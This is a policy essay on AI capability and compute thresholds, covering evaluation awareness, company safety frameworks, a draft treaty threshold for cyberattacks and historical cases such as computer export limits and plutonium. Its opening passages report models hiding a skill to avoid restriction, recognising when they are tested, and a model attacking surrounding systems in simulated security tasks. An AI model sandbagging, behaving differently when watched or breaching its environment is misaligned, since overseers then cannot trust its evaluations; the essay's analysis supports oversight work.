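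The experiment resembles a capability threshold, where a high score leads to a restriction. But Apollo had made the consequence of a high score visible to the models, so the result shows that a model can hide a skill, not that any model has done so in an official test.

Models can often recognise a test without such a hint. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

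When a model can recognise that it is being tested, tests of behaviour suffer more than tests of skill, because the model can pass a behaviour test just by being careful during it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built simulated security tasks in which the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of tests that copied the original conditions, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits better training, which may well be right, but a model that recognised the test would also have scored zero.

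For skills, the *Preparedness Framework* suggests finding a test that overcomes deliberate underperformance, or else assuming the highest level of ability that the evidence allows. Testers could, for example, briefly train the model on similar tasks, which tends to reveal a hidden skill. This requires the developer to give them much deeper access than an ordinary user has.

### The moving baseline

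Many capability thresholds describe how much help a model adds. OpenAI's High level for biology, for instance, covers a model that gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. The natural comparison is with the tools people already have, which soon include last year's models.

Suppose, for example, that a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 5 per cent chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, and that each year's new model adds 5 percentage points. A regulator forbids any model that adds more than 8 points to what existing tools offer.

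| Year | Novice's chance with the newest model | Added to the previous year's tools | Added to the tools of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2023 | 15% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 2024 | 20% | 5 points | 15 points |
| 2025 | 25% | 5 points | 20 points |

The 2023 model crosses the threshold if the baseline stays fixed at 2021. If the baseline moves, no model ever crosses it, even though the novice's chance of success has risen fivefold.

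OpenAI fixed its baselines for this reason, or at least with this effect. It measures help with biology against the tools available in 2021, and the acceleration of AI research against the pace of 2024. Anthropic similarly refers to the pace of AI progress between 2018 and 2024.

Fixed baselines also become outdated, but more slowly. A comparison group limited to the tools of 2021 has to avoid modern search engines, which now include AI answers, and its members cannot forget what they have learned from chatbots. A threshold set against a fixed baseline also eventually covers every new model, including those no more capable than models anyone can already download, and restricting these would achieve little. A regulator could use the fixed baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous and the current baseline to decide whether restricting a particular model would still help.

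The *Preparedness Framework* reintroduces a moving baseline through a clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). A single careless release could let every other company argue that its own model adds little risk, and keeping stronger safeguards than a careless developer may not require much.

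### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Companies wrote these thresholds partly because governments had not. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recount that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Because companies set these thresholds themselves, they can also change them.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It set required safeguards for each level of capability, and the company pledged to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and turned the most demanding future ones, such as preventing a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

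Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had passed one, and this uncertainty weakened its case for persuading others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that judged the strictest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

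Williams and Freund explain two further arguments in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI. Anthropic believes that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also concedes that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Any regime that lets developers judge their own models will create the same incentive.

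Critics regard the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider safety commitments from AI companies worthless. The old policy had an escape clause for competition, which Anthropic had widened in the second version, but Williams and Freund say that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. They worry that the company is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, and that a published admission of high risk will attract much less attention than a pause would have.

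Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it. Anthropic now has to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. They also prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but the reports still rely largely on the company's own account, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

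The revision also removed the threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Under the earlier policy, once a model reached that threshold, the company had to produce a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has only a higher threshold, for a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer commits Anthropic to writing the case.

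If a treaty had adopted Anthropic's definitions by reference, this change would have raised the treaty's threshold without a vote by any government. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a treaty that borrows a company's definition should copy the text of a dated version.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

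OpenAI kept its strictest wording until it had to apply it. Under the 2025 framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

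*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, called the framework's High level for cybersecurity vague because AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work. It also said the Critical level sounded "extremely high", but Astra reached that level less than 17 months later.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The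 company was still holding back its largest planned run, but smaller-scale training continued. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it restarted a large run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

OpenAI can argue that it kept to its framework. The framework requires the company to halt only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI began introducing stricter controls as soon as it suspected that Astra was Critical. It also had evidence that those safeguards worked. In a test with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities and added monitoring that can stop a task. It estimated that monitoring training and internal tests takes about 20 per cent as much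 computing as the training and tests themselves.

The objection is that this reading leaves the word "halt" with very little meaning. A company can specify safeguards quickly if it alone judges whether they are adequate. OpenAI also missed its own schedule for updating the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, when models were approaching or reaching levels that mostly dated from 2023. The threshold also does not seem to have been the main cause of the two-week pause. OpenAI later linked the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part.

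The wording of a company's pledge was a poor guide to its conduct. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic, having dropped its promise to pause, later delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI, whose framework still contained the word "halt", never stopped all work on Astra before releasing it. Each company interpreted its own threshold, so governments that want a threshold to bind developers need someone else to interpret it.

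### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI has since asked for common thresholds. *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, alongside other tests, but it doesn't suggest a perplexity value for any threshold.

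Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 and the one after that 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the geometric mean of the two probabilities. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

This measure could appeal to a regulator because it is cheap to run, has no fixed set of questions that models could eventually all answer correctly, and registers gains in algorithmic efficiency that a compute threshold misses. But companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the result. If two models assign the same probability to a page, and one divides it into 100 tokens while the other divides it into 200, a perplexity of 9 for the first corresponds to 3 for the second (because 9^100 =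 3^200). Developers could avoid this problem by measuring perplexity per character on an agreed text, provided that no model had been trained on it.

InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity could help a regulator decide which models to test, much as compute does now, but it does not measure whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

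### Drafting a threshold that states could use

The Norwegian and Finnish proposal would have an institution convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland does not say who would decide that a threshold had been crossed, or how. Participants in the OECD's meeting said that thresholds are useful when somebody can assess a model against them, and they wanted regular reassessment. To be usable, the phrase needs at least a named test, a tester, a margin for error and a review date. The draft below supplies these for cyberattacks, with illustrative numbers.

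| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | With software tools but no human help, the model can break into well-protected, widely used software |
| Test | 40 programs with serious flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. The model receives the unrepaired program and no hints, and succeeds if it runs its own code on the target machine |
| Setup | A version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with a fixed computing budget per target. Testers use both a standard harness and the developer's best one, and the higher score counts |
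| Testers | The AI institutes of two states, at least one of them foreign to the developer, working separately |
| Threshold and margin | 20 targets out of 40, with a margin of 6 either way |
| Consequence | If either institute records 14 successes or more, the parties meet within 14 days |
| Review | Every six months, or immediately if a model succeeds on 36 targets or auditors find more than two faulty ones |

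The margin comes from sampling. If a model can break into half of all such targets, its score on a sample of 40 has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. The score will be between 14 and 26 about 96 per cent of the time. Quadrupling the number of targets would halve the margin as a percentage. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the same methods tend to work on flaws in similar programs.

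The draft uses the lower end of the margin, 14, because reaching it only triggers a meeting. A model able to break into just a quarter of such targets would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching 14 in one institute's test, so governments would sometimes meet unnecessarily, which would take a few days of officials' time. If the consequence were a pause, negotiators should use the upper end, 26. British nuclear regulation also uses two values. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note that it treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

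If two institutes had reported such a result for Astra on 7 August, the day OpenAI announced its suspicion, states would have met by 21 August, almost two weeks before the release. The institutes would have needed access to an unreleased model, which neither the United States nor China guarantees to foreign testers. The draft also requires that a machine can check success within seconds. For biological weapons, testers would need long trials with human participants and a comparison group using tools from a fixed date. They would probably have to convene states on a suspicion.

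This threshold avoids the usual moving baseline because it depends on whether an attack works, not on how much help the model adds. Its meaning will still drift, because software companies already use AI to find and repair flaws. The flaws that remain should become harder to exploit, so 20 successes in 2028 may take much more skill than 20 in 2026. Testers can detect this by running an old model on every new set of targets. If a model that once broke into 20 now breaks into only 12, the targets have become harder, and the reviewers can decide whether 20 is still the right number.

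## What happened to fixed thresholds in older regimes

Regulators in other fields have had to decide whether old thresholds are still right. The United States repeatedly raised its limit on exports of powerful computers in the 1990s and early 2000s, and in 2022 it restricted exports of AI chips to China. It also applies stricter rules to banks above a set size. The IAEA has planned its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium since the 1970s. Critics have attacked all four thresholds, and the authorities responded differently each time.

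### Export limits on powerful computers

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia, because the US government feared those countries would use them to design weapons. The government rated speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which exporters could calculate from a machine's design without having to test it.

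| Limit (MTOPS) | In force from | Lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | 1992 | About 2 years |
| 1,500 | 24 February 1994 | 23 months |
| 7,000 | 25 January 1996 | 42 months |
| 12,300 | 3 August 1999 | 7 months |
| 20,000 | 10 March 2000 | 7 months |
| 28,000 | 13 October 2000 | 3 months |
| 85,000 | 19 January 2001 | 13 months |
| 190,000 | 3 March 2002 | 50 months |

The first two figures defined a "supercomputer" for export purposes. The later figures are limits for civilian buyers in about 50 countries that the US government considered a security concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there faced lower limits until October 2000.

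The United States had to negotiate even the early limits with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, because the two governments coordinated their controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), the rule that introduced the limit of 1,500, states that the United States was still seeking 2,000. Japan had refused to go that high, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

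The limit then rose because ordinary machines kept reaching it. In 1999 the government concluded that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely sold to control, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the 1994 definition of a supercomputer. The limit rose almost a thousandfold over eight years, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. That is about 2.4-fold a year.

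The limit of 7,000 stood for three and a half years while chips improved, and the US government then raised it four times in under 18 months. In July 1999 the government had promised to review its policy every six months, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2000).

#### The delay that Congress imposed

Congress tightened the system in November 1997 because it worried about the spread of weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe two cases from around that time. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Chinese military research institute allegedly bought an American machine without a licence.

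The new law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president could raise this threshold, but the change took effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it.

In August 2000 the president reported that he would raise the notice level from 12,500 to 28,000. Because of the delay, the change took effect on 26 February 2001, according to another rule in the Federal Register (2000). The delay did not apply to the licence limit, which the administration had already raised to 85,000 on 19 January, so the new notice level was only a third of the licence limit when it took effect. Congress had meanwhile shortened the delay to 60 days, so the notice level rose to 85,000 on 20 March, after 22 days at 28,000 (Bureau of Industry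 and Security, *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*, 2006).

#### GAO's criticism

The delay was supposed to give Congress time to study the president's reasons. The law required each report from him to cover whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO examined these reports repeatedly and found them inadequate.

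GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because a country could get round the limit by linking many ordinary computers that needed no licence. People had built such clusters with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS when the licence limit was 28,000. A research centre in India, one of the countries of concern, already had a cluster. However, clusters were hard to operate without a manufacturer's software, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that they could not match a single powerful machine.

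The increase to 190,000 MTOPS drew the most detailed criticism. The president's report predicted that ten companies would soon sell servers that contained 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors and came close to that rating. GAO contacted all ten in 2002 and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it and had not studied foreign supply itself. The increase also appeared to have little urgency, since in 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them.

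Defence officials told GAO that they had based the figure of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and on what the government could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. A 2001 report from the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. The limit thus separated computers by how scarce they were and no longer by how dangerous they were.

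The State Department defended the increase by arguing that clusters had made powerful computers impossible to control. If that was true, a licence requirement cost American companies sales without protecting anyone. GAO's findings show that the government had not done the work needed to support this argument, though they do not refute it. The Defense Department later added that technology changed too quickly for anyone to list every military use. That was a reasonable objection to the law, although GAO noted that the government had not asked Congress to change the requirement.

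The increase also left the United States with a higher limit than its allies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinated controls on goods with military uses, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. American companies could therefore sell some computers without a licence when their foreign competitors needed one. The forum agreed to raise its limit to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002.

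#### A new metric

By then the metric was also out of date. In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, but the government did not replace it until April 2006.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains two faults in the old formula. First, the formula counted calculations with short numbers, which cheap chips had come to perform in bulk for sound and video, so it could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. Second, it did not distinguish clusters of ordinary chips from vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and are more valuable for some national security work.

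The new metric, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only calculations with long numbers and gives vector processors more weight:

adjusted peak performance = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × weight

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Under the new limit of 0.75, a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations a second (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and any other computer above 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). A single limit could therefore restrict the machines that worried the government more tightly than those that anyone could buy.

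Several obstacles had delayed the replacement of MTOPS. Experts had proposed alternatives since 1999, but these were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. In 2002 the Commerce Secretary told GAO that Congress would have to change the law before the government could stop using MTOPS. The Wassenaar countries also had to agree, which they did in December 2005.

The new formula addressed GAO's complaint about MTOPS, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found no adequate record of why officials had chosen 0.75 as the threshold. Of the 29 computers the government had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, all but one could now go to countries such as China without a licence. The new threshold also became outdated, and Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements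 Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* describes a further increase in 2016.

### AI chips designed to fall below the limit

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Fast connections matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

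Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. At 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection speed was exactly 600. About a month after the rule appeared, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing score but a connection speed of 400. Nvidia later slowed the connections of its more powerful H100 in the same way and sold the result as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The A800 and H800 could be exported without a licence because the rule required one only for chips that met both conditions.

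Nvidia had found the feature it could reduce with the least harm to its customers. Technical progress had not made the limit outdated, since the A800 was no faster than the A100. Lowering the connection limit to 400 would have covered the A800, but Nvidia could then have reduced the connection speed again.

In October 2023 the government removed the connection speed from the test, so a processing score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also introduced a second test based on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 could need a licence if its performance density was high enough. Without this second test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more small, efficient chips.

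A second set of limits applied to less powerful chips, and exporters of these had, at a minimum, to notify the government. It covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 2,368. Its area was about 814 square millimetres, so its density was 2.9. The H20 therefore avoided the first limit because its score was just under 2,400, and the second because its density was under 3.2.

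The H20 did calculations much more slowly than the H100, but it moved data in and out of its memory faster. Memory speed matters when a model generates long answers, and the 2023 metric did not measure it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. A few months later, the government began granting licences for the H20.

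The change of metric still stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip with the A100's full processing speed simply by slowing its connections. But a manufacturer can use any published limit to work out what it may build. AI developers can likewise plan a training run that ends just below a compute threshold.

### Bank size thresholds

After the financial crisis, Congress wanted stricter supervision of banks whose failure could damage the wider economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required it for banking groups with assets of at least $50 billion. These groups faced tougher rules on matters such as how much ready cash they held, had to plan for their own failure, and underwent stress tests, in which supervisors estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession.

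Critics soon objected that the threshold covered regional banks with simple businesses. Daniel Tarullo, then the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision, suggested raising it in 2014. In May 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which stricter rules to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

Congress made this increase mainly because it had changed its mind about which banks needed strict supervision. Inflation explains very little of it. Consumer prices rose about 15 per cent between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace with them would have reached about $58 billion. The American economy grew by a little under 40 per cent before adjusting for inflation, so a threshold that kept pace with it would have reached about $69 billion.

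Silicon Valley Bank had assets of about $209 billion at the end of 2022, four times the old threshold but less than the new one. In March 2023 it failed after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, concluded that looser rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure. It estimated that in December 2022 the bank held about 9 per cent less in easily sold assets than the earlier rules would have required.

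But the old threshold might not have saved the bank. The bank lost money on bonds because interest rates rose, but the main scenario in the 2022 stress test assumed falling rates. Supervisors had also identified many of the bank's weaknesses but failed to make its managers correct them quickly.

Another weakness is that a threshold can be set at the right level and still take effect too late for a company that grows fast. The bank's assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, but the rules phased in new duties so slowly that it would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024.

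Regulators have since begun to adjust some other thresholds automatically. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted a rule that raises many of its thresholds and then adjusts them for consumer price inflation, normally every two years. For example, the rule raised the size at which a bank needs a yearly independent audit from $500 million, a figure set in 1993, to $1 billion. Prices had slightly more than doubled since then, so inflation had made the old threshold outdated. The rule covers thresholds in the FDIC's own regulations, so it does not change the $250 billion figure, which is set by law.

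### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, and sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors use the figure to plan how often to visit a site and how large a loss they should be able to detect, but states are still prohibited from diverting smaller amounts.

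Critics say the figure is too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since declassified the statement that 4 kilograms is enough for a weapon. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could make a small nuclear explosive with 1 kilogram, and they wanted the agency to lower its figure to match.

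The agency keeps the figure at 8 kilograms mainly because it includes unavoidable losses while a state converts the material and manufactures a weapon. A state that copied the Nagasaki design would need 8 kilograms if it lost just over a fifth of its plutonium along the way. These assumptions are plausible for a country making its first weapon, which is the case inspectors most need to detect. They are less convincing for a country that has access to a modern design or can recover its scrap.

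The agency also treats the figure as an approximate goal for inspections, so it does not have to match the smallest possible weapon. If the agency lowered the figure, sites with less than 8 kilograms would need closer attention, and inspectors would have to visit some other sites more often. The agency would need its member states to pay for this, including some that would face the extra inspections.

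Lowering the significant quantity for plutonium from 8 kilograms to 4 would make the official goal more demanding, but it might not improve detection much at the largest sites because the measurements would be no more accurate. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel, with a measurement error of 1 per cent, has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms in its annual accounts, ten times the current significant quantity. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks as well as the accounts.

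The critics have a strong case that 8 kilograms is a poor estimate of the minimum plutonium a competent designer needs. But the figure has not become outdated as the computer limits did, because the physics of plutonium has not changed since 1945. More people now know how to use a small amount, though that knowledge spreads much more slowly than computers improve.

### Which remedy worked better

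| Threshold | Why it came under pressure | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | Faster chips and clusters | Seven increases, then a new metric | Freed ordinary machines but also many with military uses |
| AI chip exports | Products designed to avoid it | A new metric after a year | Stopped the first products, but a new one soon avoided it |
| Bank size | Disagreement about the original figure | One fivefold increase | Freed smaller banks, one of which failed badly |
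| Plutonium | Critics considered it too high from the start | None | A stable goal that may be too lenient |

Raising a threshold worked best when it had come to cover too much. Without the increases in the computer limits, officials would have spent their time licensing desktop computers. They already had a backlog of about 700 checks on computers sold to China, some of which were no longer advanced enough to need controls. But raising a threshold does not make the items it exempts any safer. The computers that China could buy freely in 2002 were just as useful for designing weapons as when they had needed a licence.

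Changing the metric was the better remedy when the old one treated different cases alike or companies could easily avoid it. The 2006 formula was strict on vector computers and lenient on ordinary clusters, which no single MTOPS figure could have been. But both new metrics still depended on numbers, which needed further revision. The chip case shows that the government could replace a metric in about a year when it did not need the agreement of Congress or dozens of other countries.

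A fixed threshold made sense only for plutonium, because its danger changes slowly and frequent revision would unsettle an agreement among nearly all states. One for computers would have failed within a few years.

The computer limits are the closest match to AI in speed of change, though AI changes faster. The limit for China took about six years to rise from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, a 27-fold increase. Frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, so it increases by that much in about two years and more than doubles during a 180-day delay. The bank and plutonium thresholds are poor guides to how often an AI threshold will need revision, and the chip controls are more useful for predicting how companies will respond to one.

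The computer limits only rose, and the last increase began with a request from a coalition of computer companies. They are a less complete guide to how a compute threshold for AI should change, because that threshold may have to fall if its purpose is to catch a particular dangerous capability. Of these four cases, only the 2023 chip rule tightened a threshold after companies had adapted to it, and one government made that rule on its own authority.

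## Choosing a rule for revising a threshold

In the 1990s the US government usually raised its limits on computer exports only after ordinary computers had reached them. To avoid the same delay, drafters of an AI threshold should decide at the outset what evidence would show that it is out of date, and what will then change it. The rule they choose also determines whether a compute threshold rises or falls over time.

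### Signs that a threshold needs revision

The easiest signs to track are how many new models cross the threshold each year and how many firms train them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the common threshold of 10^26 operations as one meant to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. If five companies can each complete two training runs of that size a year, a regulator should expect about ten new models. If forty appear and the same five companies trained them, each company is probably releasing more versions, but if thirty companies trained them, the training has become affordable and the threshold now covers small developers.

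A high count may mean that the threshold is too low, or that the extra models deserve attention. The regulator should therefore record what its reviews find. If 38 of 40 reviews lead to no action, the regulator has good grounds for raising the threshold, but if 20 reveal a serious problem, it needs more staff.

The ratio of the threshold to the largest training run shows whether a rule written for frontier models still applies mainly to them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 10^25 operations, now the EU's threshold, was about half of the largest known run. It is a fiftieth of Grok 4's training run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26, and said that covering smaller models would be very cautious and carry the greatest risk of over-inclusion. Training runs have since grown so much that the EU's threshold now covers such models, though no one decided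 that it should. Since the largest run may be secret, a regulator needs confidential reports from developers to calculate the ratio.

Testers cannot tell from either figure whether dangerous models are escaping oversight. They need to know the least compute with which anyone has produced a capability the regime is meant to catch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use capability tests to recalibrate a compute threshold, but would not rely on them alone to trigger a pause, because they can miss unknown risks. Every three months, an institute could test a sample of models from below the threshold, including small ones distilled from large ones, and record the smallest that shows each capability. If a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations can break into well-protected software, a threshold of 10^25 no longer catches that danger. The true minimum may be lower, because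 the institute will not have tested every model.

Serious incidents involving models below the threshold are the most convincing sign that it is too high, but by then the harm has been done. A regulator can easily miss these incidents if only the developers of covered models have to report them. Hospitals, banks and others who suffer the harm need a way to report it too. Investigators must then ask whether oversight of the model would have prevented or reduced the harm. For example, a lower threshold would not have helped if a company gave an ordinary chatbot the password to its payment system.

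A law can require a review whenever one of these signs passes a stated value. It might require one when the threshold falls below a twentieth of the largest training run, or when testers find a listed capability in two models below the threshold. Both could happen in the same month, even though the first calls for raising the threshold and the second for lowering it.

### Revision by decision

Seven rules are available, and a regime can combine them.

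| Rule | What changes the outcome | What firms know in advance | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value with discretion | A regulator's decision | The current value | Nobody acts |
| Scheduled review | A decision by a set date | When the next decision is due | The interval is too long |
| Expiry unless renewed | A vote to renew | When the rule may end | The rule lapses |
| Indexed threshold | A formula | Future values, if the formula uses only dates | The trend changes |
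| Relative threshold | The largest training run | The current value, and that it should not fall | One developer moves it for everyone |
| Several criteria combined | Prices, revenue or user numbers | Most of their own figures | Firms stay below one criterion |
| Presumption with rebuttal and designation | Rulings on single models | Whether the presumption applies | Too many cases, or missed ones |

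The AI Act uses a fixed value with discretion. The European Commission can change the figure, but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the Act does not specify a formula for doing so. Firms can plan around the current value, and some will aim just below it, but they cannot predict the next one. The usual failure is that officials leave the threshold unchanged, because an official who raises it may be blamed if a newly exempt model causes harm, while few people notice the drawbacks of leaving it alone. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to examine the 2023 American threshold at least every couple of months.

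Scheduled reviews make inaction harder, because officials must decide by a set date whether to keep the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US federal agencies in which all the agencies reported that periodic reviews had at least sometimes led to real improvements in their rules. Such improvements were more likely when the underlying science or technology was changing. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval to follow.

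The right interval depends on how far a threshold can drift before it misleads:

interval in years = log(tolerated drift) ÷ log(yearly change)

Suppose a regulator can tolerate a threshold that is wrong by a factor of 3. If the threshold is meant to follow the frontier, and frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, the interval between revisions is log 3 ÷ log 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. If the threshold is meant to follow a dangerous capability, the interval is a year when efficiency improves 3-fold annually and less than five months when it improves 16-fold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Without the reviews, 5-fold annual growth would cancel out that increase in about 17 months.

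Firms that know when a threshold will change can rush to finish a training run before a stricter rule takes effect, or delay a release until a looser one does. Reviews can also become a formality, as the US president's reports to Congress on the computer export limits did.

An expiry clause ends the threshold on a set date unless someone renews it. This forces a decision, but it favours anyone who wants no threshold at all, since they only have to delay. It also leaves firms unsure whether to prepare for duties that may disappear. The American law behind the computer export limits had such a clause and lapsed in August 2001. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018, so presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. A treaty body would probably have no such powers, so its expiry clause should name a fallback value that most parties dislike, which would give them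 a reason to negotiate.

### Revision by formula

An indexed threshold changes by a formula, so officials do not have to decide on each revision. The simplest formula depends only on the date and might, for example, multiply the threshold by 5 every January. Firms can then calculate the threshold for any future year, and they cannot influence it after the law passes.

The weakness is that errors in the formula compound. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold over 13 years. Doubling every six months is 4-fold growth a year, which would give only 67-million-fold growth over 13 years. The reported total implies about 4.5-fold growth a year, and this small difference in the yearly rate changes the 13-year total by a factor of about five.

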